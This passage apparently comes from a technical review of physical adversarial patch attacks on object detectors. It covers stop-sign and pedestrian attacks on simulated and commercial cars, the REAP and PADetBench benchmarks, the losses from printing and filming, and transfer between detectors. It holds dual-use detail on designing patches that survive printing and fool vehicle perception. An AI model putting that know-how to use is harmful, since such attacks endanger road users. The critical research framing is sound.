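The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the baseline. In one, the car always stopped for a clean sign at all three speeds. Another, according to the text, includes only cases in which the car never ran a clean sign, yet it omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. The zeros are therefore most reliable for the combinations in both tables: RP2 at 25 mph, FTE on YOLOv3 at 25 and 30 mph, and FTE on YOLOv5 at all three speeds.

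The result changed when the car braked more gently. At a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, so it must detect the sign at long range, where FTE hides it best. The car ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The paper reports no clean-sign runs for these settings, and YOLOv5 detects a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres, so the patch may not have caused all of these failures.

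The team then showed that stop-sign attacks can defeat this simulated car if the attacker designs them for it. Earlier attacks trained on all sign sizes equally often. A camera sees a sign of real width $L$ at distance $D$ with a width in the image of $s = Lf/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. If the car moves at a steady speed $v$ and the camera takes $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames $F$ at each size follows

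$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

A sign appears 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 60 pixels wide. The new method, SysAdv, samples sign sizes in this proportion. It also ignores distances at which the car can no longer stop or can't yet detect the sign. Narrowing the range matters because one patch can't work well at every size. An RP2 patch trained on signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 81.1% of simulated frames at 15 to 20 metres, while one trained on signs 30 to 416 pixels wide hid it in only 1.0%.

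With both changes, the car ran the RP2 sign in all ten runs at 25 mph. For FTE on YOLOv5, it ran the sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph, although the 25 mph result needed an extra smoothing term. The attacker had full access to the detector, and the tests did not use a real car. The earlier results of zero therefore apply only to the published patches under these settings and do not guarantee that a car with such a detector is safe.

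Patches on people worked better, without redesign. When Wang and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' T-shirt attack in the same system, the car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs. The rate ranged from zero for YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 at 25 mph to 100% for YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph. Their results table does not include an ordinary shirt for comparison.

### REAP: patches rendered onto real signs

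Testing an attack on a few printed signs can't establish how well it works across a whole road network. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photos from the Mapillary Vistas dataset. For each sign, they worked out how a patch stuck to it would look in the photo.

Software traces the outline of the sign, fits an ellipse or polygon to it, and compares the shape with the predicted sign type. Four points on the outline determine a perspective transformation that tilts and scales the patch to match the sign. People checked the annotations and corrected mistakes.

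The lighting step changes each pixel value $P$ of the patch to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. On a shaded sign with percentiles of 0.1 and 0.5, white becomes 0.5 and black becomes 0.1, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. Both steps have usable derivatives, so an attacker can also train a patch through them.

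To check the rendering, the team photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. The perspective method placed the patch's corners more accurately than simpler methods, with an average error of 1.13 versus 1.72 for shifting and scaling alone. The chosen lighting method had an error of 0.110, only slightly lower than the best alternative's 0.113.

The main version of the REAP benchmark has 100 sign classes. A simpler version, REAP-S, groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size. Hingun and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, the single-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer detector DINO, with full access to each. They trained one patch per class, using 5 images for REAP and 50 for REAP-S. RP2 and a version of DPatch placed on the sign performed about equally well, so they mainly report results for the DPatch version.

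An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. The table compares success rates on REAP-S with those on a typical synthetic test, which puts a drawn sign at a random place on a background photo.

| Patch, in inches | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | REAP-S | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 10 | Synthetic | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
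| 10 × 20 | REAP-S | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| 10 × 20 | Synthetic | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | REAP-S | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | Synthetic | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing attacks fail on most images. That is true of the smallest patch, but the largest succeeded on more than 80% of signs. On the main version with 100 classes, the share of signs that the detectors missed or mislabelled rose as follows:

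| Patch, in inches | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

REAP notes that its largest patch is about the size of the RP2 stickers, so it does not contradict the original RP2 result. On a 36-inch stop sign, the two strips would cover about 37% of the surface, while the smallest patch would cover 9%. REAP argues that a patch large enough to work is also large enough for people to notice.

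Some figures in the REAP paper's text understate how often the attack succeeds. According to the conclusion, a clearly visible patch fools an undefended model on less than 28% of signs. On REAP-S, the success rate was about that low only against DINO with the smallest patch, and the largest patch succeeded far more often on both versions of the benchmark. The text also puts the increase in missed signs from the smallest patch on REAP-S at 8 to 12 points, but the increases in the results table are 23 to 32 points. The paper originally contained only REAP-S, so the sentence may be left over from an earlier version.

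The synthetic test overestimated the attack's success rate in every row. It also predicted poorly which signs were vulnerable, because classes with high success rates in the synthetic test often had modest ones on real photos. With the largest patch, nearly every synthetic attack worked, so the results barely distinguish one class from another. The team also made the synthetic patches on drawn signs, so the two tests differ in their training images as well as their test images. Some of the gap may come from differences between the patches.

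Lighting explains much of the gap. When the team pasted patches onto real signs without adjusting the patches' brightness and contrast, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry made less difference. A patch left at full contrast has an advantage over everything else in the photo. Out-of-range pixel values gave DPatch a similar but far larger advantage.

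Training on five images per class may have weakened the attack. The team added random colour changes and noise during training, which did not help. The main experiments did not test whether training on hundreds of photos would produce a stronger patch.

Hingun and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains the detector on patched signs, as a baseline defence. With the smallest patch on REAP-S, the attack success rate fell to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN, 12.7% for YOLOF and 0.1% for DINO. With the largest, it was still 53.6% for Faster R-CNN and 64.3% for YOLOF, but only 4.3% for DINO. The paper's conclusion reports a loss of about 5 points of mAP on clean images, but in the main results clean mAP rose slightly for two detectors and by 6 points for DINO.

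The hardened DINO detector did suspiciously well on REAP, missing 9.4% of clean signs but only 1.2% of signs with a medium patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence that a sign is present. Pasting patches onto blank walls would test this. Patches transferred from other models also failed against it, and attacks using a separate patch for every sign succeeded only 2.7% of the time. The team tentatively concludes that the model is robust and asks for more research.

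### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in one car. For their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues tested four 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands, which they kept anonymous. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits, and one recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign.

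The team made RP2, SIB and FTE stickers, each trained once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, to hide a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. They had no access to the cars' software. They drove each car towards each sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away, on sunny afternoons with similar light. A hiding attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. They repeated each test three times, and the cars recognised the signs without stickers every time.

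Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign in all three runs, both from the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The two successes were RP2 trained on Faster R-CNN and SIB trained on YOLOv5. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work on these cars. FTE had the highest published rate, at 89.8%, and failed in every test, while RP2 had the lowest, at 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes.

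The paper estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%, and even that figure is correct only if every model of a brand uses the same system.

While looking for an explanation, the team found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work continuously, because the car stores the sign after a single detection. For the same reason, an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

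Wang and colleagues turned this into two new success rates. They divide the approach, of length $d$, into $n$ distance bands, in which the attack hides the sign in a share $f_i$ of frames or creates a false one in a share $g_i$. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs a time $t$ to store a sign, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so:

$$SysHA=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad SysAA = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

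Under the first formula, RP2's success rate against YOLOv2 falls from 56.8% to 6.6%, SIB's against YOLOv3 from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE's against YOLOv5 from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's appearing attack scores 87.6% under the second formula. When transferred to six other detectors, SIB's hiding attack scored 12.4% and its appearing attack scored 64.2%.

These numbers depend heavily on $t$. The experiments showed only that one second is long enough, so the team averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames over a 30-metre approach at 30 mph, the first formula gives 79% if the car needs a full second and less than 1% if it needs 0.05 seconds.

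The same formula suggests that driving at 5 mph made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The last 50 metres take about 22 seconds at that speed, but less than 4 at 30 mph. If the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it hides it for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph. The team drove at 5 mph because that was the car park's speed limit.

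Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and both successful attacks fooled a car with memory. The cars' detectors probably differ too much from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN for most of the patches to transfer, but testing this would require access to the cars' software.

A later test gives some support to the prediction that false signs are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, an attack that makes cars detect signs that aren't there. The researchers drove two commercial cars past their printed signs ten times in each scenario, moving the car away and clearing its memory between runs. Across all runs, the dashboards displayed a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign 97% of the time. The cars and attacks differ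 from those in the earlier study, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% can't be attributed to memory alone.

Work published in 2026 continues to test parts of the system separately. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* puts patches on trucks in a driving simulator but illustrates the result with example images and does not count collisions or missed stops. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tests RP2 again, using two printed bars that cover about 19% of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. Four ordinary image classifiers, each tested at four distances from 0.76 to 4.58 metres, classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained with the paper's defence did so in 12 of 16. These results are limited evidence about a car's detector because the sample is small and a detector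 would first have to find the sign, from much further away.

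## What changes when a patch is printed and filmed

When software pastes a patch into a photo, the detector receives nearly the same pixels that the optimiser chose. When the patch is printed and filmed, the printer, the light in the scene, the lens, the sensor and at least two rounds of image processing all change it before it reaches the detector. How much of the effect survives varies between experiments. In one test filmed from above, a print on the roof of a Jeep had no visible effect on the detector. In another, prints on car roofs in a side street cut the detector's score by about two-thirds or more.

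### From the image file to the detector

Suppose a patch has narrow stripes whose brightness alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, a contrast of 0.8. The numbers in this example are invented, but any printed patch goes through the steps below.

1. **Printer.** Ink covers a smaller range of colours than a screen, so the stripes come out at 0.75 and 0.20. The non-printability score in the training loss is there to limit this change.
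2. **Paper or cloth.** Glossy paper can reflect the sun as a white glare that hides part of the pattern. Cloth softens the edges of the print, and it folds.
3. **Light.** In shade, the stripes might send the camera half as much light, which gives 0.375 and 0.10.
4. **Distance and angle.** From further away, fewer camera pixels cover the patch. If one pixel covers a light stripe and a dark one, it records their average, about 0.24, and the pattern is gone. A view from the side squeezes the stripes together and has the same effect sooner.
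5. **Lens and sensor.** Poor focus and movement blend neighbouring stripes as well. The sensor adds noise, and it records everything above a certain brightness as the same white.
6. **Processing in the camera.** The camera adjusts brightness and colour balance, removes noise, sharpens edges and compresses the file. If it brightens the photo by a factor of 1.8, stripes that are still separate come out at about 0.68 and 0.18.
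7. **Resizing.** Many detectors shrink the image first. Going from 1,920 pixels across to 416 turns a patch 92 pixels wide into one 20 pixels wide, which blends the stripes once more.

In this example, the colour and brightness changes reduce the contrast from 0.8 to 0.5, but the stripes remain. Blending removes them completely. Broad stripes would survive at the same distance, which is an argument for building patches from superpixels.

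EOT simulates some of these steps during training by varying the patch's size, angle and brightness. It can prepare the patch only for changes that the attacker includes.

### What a good printer loses

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how much weaker patches become when printed. They photographed five objects, including a cup and a small model car, from half a metre away. For each object, they trained patches with two attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They used DPatch against YOLOv3 and Robust DPatch, the library's name for Lee and Kolter's attack, against Faster R-CNN. They pasted each patch into the photo, then printed the patch on heavy paper with an industrial printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed the object again.

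Without a patch, the average confidence was 0.96 for YOLOv3 and 0.98 for Faster R-CNN. The table shows the confidence with a patch.

| Object | YOLOv3, pasted | YOLOv3, printed | Faster R-CNN, pasted | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Stop sign | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Bottle | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Cup | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
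| Potted plant | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Printing removed about four-fifths of the average effect on YOLOv3 and three-quarters of the effect on Faster R-CNN. The test had no printed control, so some of the remaining effect may come from the sticker simply covering part of the object.

The patches were weak even before printing. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the pasted patches would have hidden only the cup and the plant, both from YOLOv3, and the printed ones would have hidden nothing. Biton and colleagues used the library's default settings, with at most 1,000 training iterations, whereas Lee and Kolter ran 300,000. Biton and colleagues also don't list any random changes of size, angle or lighting among their training settings. Their experiment therefore shows how patches made with the library's default settings perform when printed. A patch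 trained for longer, with random transformations, might lose less of its effect.

Biton and colleagues compared photos of printed patches with digitally pasted versions. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest change in a single pixel averaged 221 between the pasted and printed patches, compared with 75 between two photos of the same untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart. The share of pixels that changed is less informative, because sensor noise shifts most values slightly. It was 99.34% between the pasted and printed patches, but it also averaged 78% between the two photos of the untouched scene.

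### Training in front of the camera

Biton and colleagues then ran the whole training loop in the physical environment. Their method, PAPLA, projects the patch onto the object, photographs the result, updates the patch and projects the new version. This eliminates the effects of ink and paper, and the patch adapts to the light and the camera during training.

When the DPatch pattern was projected onto a stop sign, YOLOv3's confidence fell to 0, compared with 1.00 with a printed sticker. The projected and printed figures were 0.15 and 0.65 for a cup, 0.16 and 0.96 for the model car, and 0.26 and 0.86 for a potted plant. The comparison favours the projector because it adds light to the scene. By the paper's measure of overall image change, the projected patches altered the photos about four times as much as the stickers did. Projecting random colours at the same strength would show how much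 of the fall was due to the light alone.

The effect also depended on the exact viewpoint. The camera had two lenses side by side, and in a second test the team took the higher of the two confidence scores. The car then scored 0.59 instead of 0.16, and the cup 0.53 instead of 0.15. A pattern that works for one lens may fail for the other.

In 81 runs on the model car, distance had the largest influence on how much the patch reduced the detector's confidence. The median fall was 0.65% at half a metre, 15.91% at 1 metre and 76.53% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, YOLOv3 did not detect the car even without a patch. The attack was therefore most effective where the detector was already close to failing, so the large fall at 1.5 metres may be due as much to the detector's weakness at that range as to the patch.

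An attacker would also need a clear view of a stationary target. The colour of the surface matters too. The projected pattern reduced Faster R-CNN's confidence to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by less than half on orange and blue ones. The team also tried the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign.

### Coloured light and overexposure

Researchers would not need to print patches to test them if software could imitate every step between the file and the camera. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how closely software can do this. They arranged seven objects indoors, including a bottle, a tennis racket and a picture of a person, and placed beside them a patch made with Lee and Kolter's method and printed on ordinary paper. They varied the patch's size and angle and the light in the room, made the matching changes in software, and ran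 YOLOv3 on the physical and simulated versions.

Geometric changes had similar effects on the printed and pasted patches, although the pasted patch was stronger throughout. Both kept working when rotated by up to 40 degrees about two axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees about the third, presumably the camera's line of sight. The patch also had to be near its target. In one test, the pasted patch no longer affected the tennis racket once the gap between them reached about 400 pixels.

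Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and turned up the lamp. When parts of the image turned plain white, the printed patch stopped working and YOLOv3 did as well as it had with no patch. Brightening the image in software did not have this effect. The likely reason is that an overexposed sensor doesn't record the pattern. If two areas of the patch should register as 1.2 and 1.6 on a scale that ends at 1, both become 1 and the difference between them is lost. A camera on automatic exposure would usually compensate, so the patch would fail this way mainly in sudden glare.

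The same rule did not hold for a second type of patch, which has to overlap the object it hides. The team tested this patch against YOLOv5, and the table shows the detector's confidence in three objects with the patch in place.

| Light in the room | Person (picture) | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 lux | 0.541 | 0.258 | 0 |
| 15 lux | 0.162 | 0 | 0.377 |
| 35 lux | 0.043 | 0 | 0.700 |
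| 61 lux | 0.009 | 0 | 0.710 |

The patch worked better in brighter light on the person and the bottle, but worse on the racket. Schack and colleagues don't list the detector's confidence without a patch at each light level, so the zero confidence for the racket at 6 lux may be partly due to the darkness. A test of only the racket would have led to the opposite conclusion about lighting from a test of only the bottle.

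The paper's main result is that recolouring a photo in software does not reproduce the effect of coloured light on a printed patch. YOLOv3 scored an mAP of 0.40 when a coloured lamp lit the scene, but 0.14 when the team recoloured a normal photo to match, so the software version made the patch look much stronger than it was. Across the whole range of hues, the printed patch failed under light from blue to purple, while shifting the hue in software caused only slight disturbances, and at different hues.

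Part of the reason is that a blue lamp emits hardly any red or green light, so the red and green areas of a print both look nearly black. A hue shift in software might instead turn red areas green and green areas blue, which keeps them distinct.

The size of the gap is less certain. Schack and colleagues recoloured the photo with a small neural network, trained to choose one brightness, contrast, hue and saturation setting for the whole image. Of their 28 photos, they used 23 for training and one for the final test, and the match was poor. Some of the gap may therefore come from inaccurate recolouring, which better software could improve. The difference between an mAP of 0.14 and 0.40 could also amount to about two objects, since a detector that found one object out of seven would score 0.14.

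Schack and colleagues acknowledge that they used one indoor scene, few objects and one kind of paper. Their results are good evidence that adjusting brightness or hue in EOT poorly reproduces the effect of real lighting, but they don't provide a correction factor that other teams could apply.

### Patches for more than one camera

Different cameras record different pixel values when they photograph the same print. In the repeated photos of an untouched scene, Biton and colleagues found that the largest change in any pixel was between 33 and 78 on an iPhone 16, and between 88 and 125 on a dashboard camera. Cameras also differ in how they balance colours and sharpen edges. A patch adjusted until it works on one phone may therefore fail on another, and the paper describing it may contain nothing that explains why.

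Wei, Wang and colleagues studied this problem in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* (2024). According to *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, they examined the processing inside the camera and showed that differences between cameras can strongly affect how stable an attack is. They therefore designed patches to work across many cameras. During training, the attacker varies the camera's processing along with other transformations such as angle and size. Like those transformations, the processing needs usable derivatives, so the attacker has to find a suitable approximation of it.

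A paper should therefore name the printer, the camera model and the camera settings so that others can reproduce its printed results.

### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* reports the strongest negative result. The team hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep around a property in the California desert and recorded 22 videos, mostly from a height of 400 feet (122 metres). They used Lee and Kolter's method to attack four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO, and the team had trained the other three further on satellite photos (the xView dataset), aerial photos of cars (COWC) and drone photos of a military vehicle (OATML).

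The patches worked when pasted into photos. This table gives mAP, with average recall in brackets, for two of the detectors. The untrained patches are random pixels.

| Pasted patch | COWC detector | OATML detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 (0.62) | 0.71 (0.77) |
| 160 pixels, untrained | 0.40 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.76) |
| 160 pixels, trained | 0.19 (0.49) | 0.14 (0.74) |
| 320 pixels, untrained | 0.27 (0.38) | 0.71 (0.76) |
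| 320 pixels, trained | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.02 (0.73) |

On the OATML detector, the large patch cut mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, so the detector still found nearly as many vehicles as before. Most of the damage must have come from false boxes, as it did in the benchmark by Labarbarie and colleagues. On the COWC detector, the large patch also suppressed real detections.

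The team fixed 4-by-4-foot prints to the roof of the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They expected the detector to draw false boxes on the prints and miss nearby objects, but they found no frame in which it did either. The result was the same for every detector, print size and type of paper they tried.

They then ran several checks to find out which step had failed. Close-up phone photos of the prints produced many false boxes, while a photo of a white wall produced none, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted into the desert footage also worked, so the desert was not the problem. A phone photo of the Jeep with several prints attached produced no false boxes. The most likely remaining causes are the size of the patch in the image and the light on it.

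Size is a convincing explanation. Each pixel of a satellite photo in xView covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 metres across, which is larger than most buildings. The team printed it about 40 times smaller in each direction. If the drone's camera captured 150 metres of ground across its 1,920 pixels, the print would have been about 16 pixels wide, and each camera pixel would have blended about 100 patch pixels. In a test on a pasted patch, shrinking it to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove the effect, although the paper shows this for only one image.

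The training may have made the patches more fragile than necessary. The team trained all but one patch without Lee and Kolter's random transformations, and for that one they varied only the size. In *Suppress with a Patch*, a patch trained at one fixed position lost most of its effect when it moved by a single pixel. However, the patch trained at varying sizes did no better in the desert, so varying the size alone was not enough.

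The detectors also performed poorly. The paper's example frames come from the xView version, which had an mAP of 0.05 on clean test photos, compared with 0.22 for the baseline in the contest that introduced the dataset. This detector labelled the Jeep a haul truck in one frame and a building in another.

The team lists most of these limits. They had little computing power, tried one attack and few settings, used a narrow range of printing methods, and judged some results by eye. They also say an attack should beat simple camouflage to count as a serious threat, but they did not test any camouflage. They nevertheless call physical attacks "entirely ineffective" in their impact statement. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that patches trained on satellite and aerial photos at one scale, mostly without random transformations, had no effect when printed small and filmed from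 high up.

### Cars in a street and a car park

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) also attacked a detector of cars filmed from above, and reported success. Their set-up differed from the desert experiment in nearly every respect.

| | Jeep experiment | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Faster R-CNN, four versions | YOLOv3, trained on aerial photos of cars |
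| Photos used to train the patch | Public datasets | The street and car park under attack |
| Random changes during training | None, except size for one patch | Size, rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, weather |
| What the loss targets | The whole detection loss | The highest objectness score |
| Height of the camera | Mostly 122 m | 40 m and 60 m |
| Print on the roof | 1.22 × 1.22 m | 1.19 × 0.84 m |

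Du and colleagues also tried a patch that leaves the car untouched. The driver parks between three strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. In their example photos, a roof patch lowered the scores of two cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and the strips lowered another car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. None of the three would count as a detection at the 0.5 threshold they used to collect detections.

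Nobody can photograph a moving car twice under identical conditions, with and without a patch. Du and colleagues therefore compared average scores over two sets of frames. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, published in 2026, uses the same measure, the objectness score ratio:

$$OSR=\frac{\bar{s}_{patch}}{\bar{s}_{clean}}$$

$\bar{s}_{patch}$ is the car's average objectness score over all the frames with a patch, and $\bar{s}_{clean}$ is its average over all the frames without one. A ratio of 0.25 means that the patch removed three-quarters of the score. For the side street, the 2026 paper gives these ratios:

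| Patch and conditions | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, car moving | 0.343 | 0.286 |
| Roof, parked in sun | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| Roof, parked in shade | 0.255 | 0.197 |
| Strips, parked in sun | 0.429 | 0.748 |

The table's caption credits Du and colleagues, and the sites, camera heights and print sizes match theirs, so these figures are probably theirs too and should not count as a second, independent success.

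The paper's main finding is that the strips worked better than the roof patch on screen but worse in print. In the pasted tests, the strips reduced the objectness score by an average of 85.51% and the roof patch by 72.59%. Untrained versions reduced it by 20.65% and 29.06%, respectively. In print, the roof patch reduced the score by 66% to 80% in the side street, about as much as it had on screen, while the strips reduced it by 57% and 25%. If the printed figures are indeed older, the two sets of results come from different patches, and the comparison is only rough.

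The paper suggests that the strips depend on the exact layout of car, ground and pattern, which small placement errors disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. Blending may also affect the strips more, because a strip 20 centimetres wide spans fewer camera pixels than a roof patch 84 centimetres wide and so loses its pattern at a shorter distance.

The roof patch did not always work: in the car park, filmed from 60 metres, its ratios were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for different cars and lighting. The paper's abstract quotes only the side street's range, 0.197 to 0.343. A ratio of 0.746 is a fall of about 25%, a smaller fall than an untrained roof patch caused in the pasted tests. No untrained print was tested in the car park, so there is no way to tell whether the optimised pattern contributed anything in that case.

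One of the paper's conclusions depends on which measure is used. It reports that adding simulated rain, fog, snow and other weather to training did not help, because patches trained without weather usually reduced objectness more. But by mAP, which its results table also gives, the patches trained with weather were stronger in all six comparisons. For the strips on ordinary photos, for example, mAP was 4.93% with weather training and 7.46% without. An attacker who cares whether the detector reports the car would probably choose the patches trained with weather, which the paper recommends against.

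Smoothness made a much larger difference. Strips trained with weather but without the total variation term reduced objectness by only 33.18%, while including the term at a moderate weight raised the reduction to about 80%. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the same term hardly mattered when patches were pasted onto images of people. Seen from above, even a pasted patch takes up only a small part of the image, so fine detail is lost before it reaches the detector. That could explain why smoothness helps here without any printing.

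### Tests that other teams can repeat

Every printed test so far used its own scene, camera and weather, so the results are hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* addresses this by keeping a real scene but showing the patches on a flat screen instead of printing them. The researchers stood life-sized cardboard figures of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and placed the screen in front of them. This let them change the patch while keeping its position and the figure's pose the same. A black screen and a patch of random noise served as controls. The researchers varied the distance from 2 to 9 metres, the horizontal angle by up to 45 degrees either way and the vertical angle by up to 20.

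Their superpixel patches lowered the detector's score more than the patch by Thys and colleagues did at most distances and angles. All the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, but not steadily. At some distances the results jumped even though the figure and patch had not changed, which the team attributes to lighting and losses in the camera. A test at a single distance, such as Niederhut's at 2 metres, could easily coincide with one of these jumps.

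When the team tested the patches on real people, both kinds had only partial success, and most shifts and rotations made them fail. The team also tested the patches on detectors they had not trained against, but did not report the figures because the results "were not good enough". This disclosure is useful because readers of other papers can't tell how many such results went unpublished.

The rig shows the patch on a screen, so it does not test the effects of the printer, the paper or the folds in a shirt. The screen also produces its own light, so the patch does not darken in the shade as a print would. The rig's score is the detector's average confidence, which does not measure how often the detector misses the person. With a detection threshold of 0.5, an average of 0.45 could mean that the score is 0.45 in every frame and the detector always misses the person, or that the score is 0.9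 in half of the frames and zero in the rest, and the detector misses the person half the time.

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) moved the whole test into CARLA, a driving simulator. The team took the patterns from 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs, applied them to 3D models and ran 48 detectors on the images. The simulator sets the weather, the sun's position and the camera's distance and angle, and repeats the same views for every attack. Outdoor tests can't do this, because the shadows move while someone changes the patch. The benchmark also includes a set of clean objects and a set with random noise, and the team reports more than 8,000 evaluations in all.

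PADetBench defines attack success in yet another way:

$$ASR = 1-\frac{M_{attack}}{M_{clean}}$$

where $M$ is a score such as mAP or average recall. If recall is 0.90 on clean objects and 0.45 on patterned ones, the success rate is 50%. If recall with random noise is 0.80, noise alone would have scored 11%, so readers need both numbers. Lian and colleagues recommend recall for judging physical attacks. It suits attacks that hide objects, because false boxes on the pattern don't lower it as they lower mAP.

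PADetBench uses a simulator partly because the losses between the digital and the physical world are hard to control and predict. The simulator avoids those losses, so it can't measure them. An attack that leads in PADetBench works from many angles and in many kinds of light, as CARLA renders them, but it may still fail once it is printed. *REAP* has more realistic backgrounds because it renders patches onto photos of real signs, but it doesn't measure the losses from printing and filming either.

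*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) accounts for viewpoint by calculating attack gain separately for each group of similar distances and angles. This is useful because distance alone can lower the detector's score for a person, as it did in the screen rig even when the screen was black. Separate figures also show where an attack works. In the projector experiment, a single average over all distances would have hidden how much of the effect came from the views at 1.5 metres.

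## Transfer to other detectors and datasets

Someone who wears a patch in public seldom knows which detector analyses the camera's footage, so the patch has to work on models and scenes it wasn't trained on. Published results disagree widely on how well patches do this. Niederhut's shirts, with patterns trained against YOLO, never fooled Faster R-CNN, while Liu and colleagues reported that DPatch ruined the performance of almost any detector. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences in how well patches transfer, but much of it comes from how each team ran its test.

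### Shared data, shared backbones

Two detectors may share a weakness because they were trained on the same photos, and most detectors in these tests were trained on COCO. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, cite an earlier study by Staff and colleagues, who attacked detectors that each had their own training set. The attack transferred better between detectors whose training data overlapped more.

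Detectors with similar backbones compute similar features, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one detector may disrupt them in another. The transfer table in Cheng and colleagues' *DePatch* paper offers some evidence for this. It gives average precision on the Inria photos, where clean photos score about 100% and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Patch trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet |
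|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 20.06% | 32.09% | 60.41% | 55.00% | 53.70% | 66.13% |
| YOLOv5 | 38.56% | 56.16% | 40.32% | 53.68% | 51.45% | 64.72% |
| Faster R-CNN | 34.99% | 25.67% | 39.37% | 22.88% | 25.93% | 29.01% |

RetinaNet is a single-stage detector, like YOLO, but it normally has the same kind of backbone as Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN patch reduced it to 29.01%, while the two YOLO patches left it at about 65%. In this case, the backbone seems to matter more than whether the detector uses proposals.

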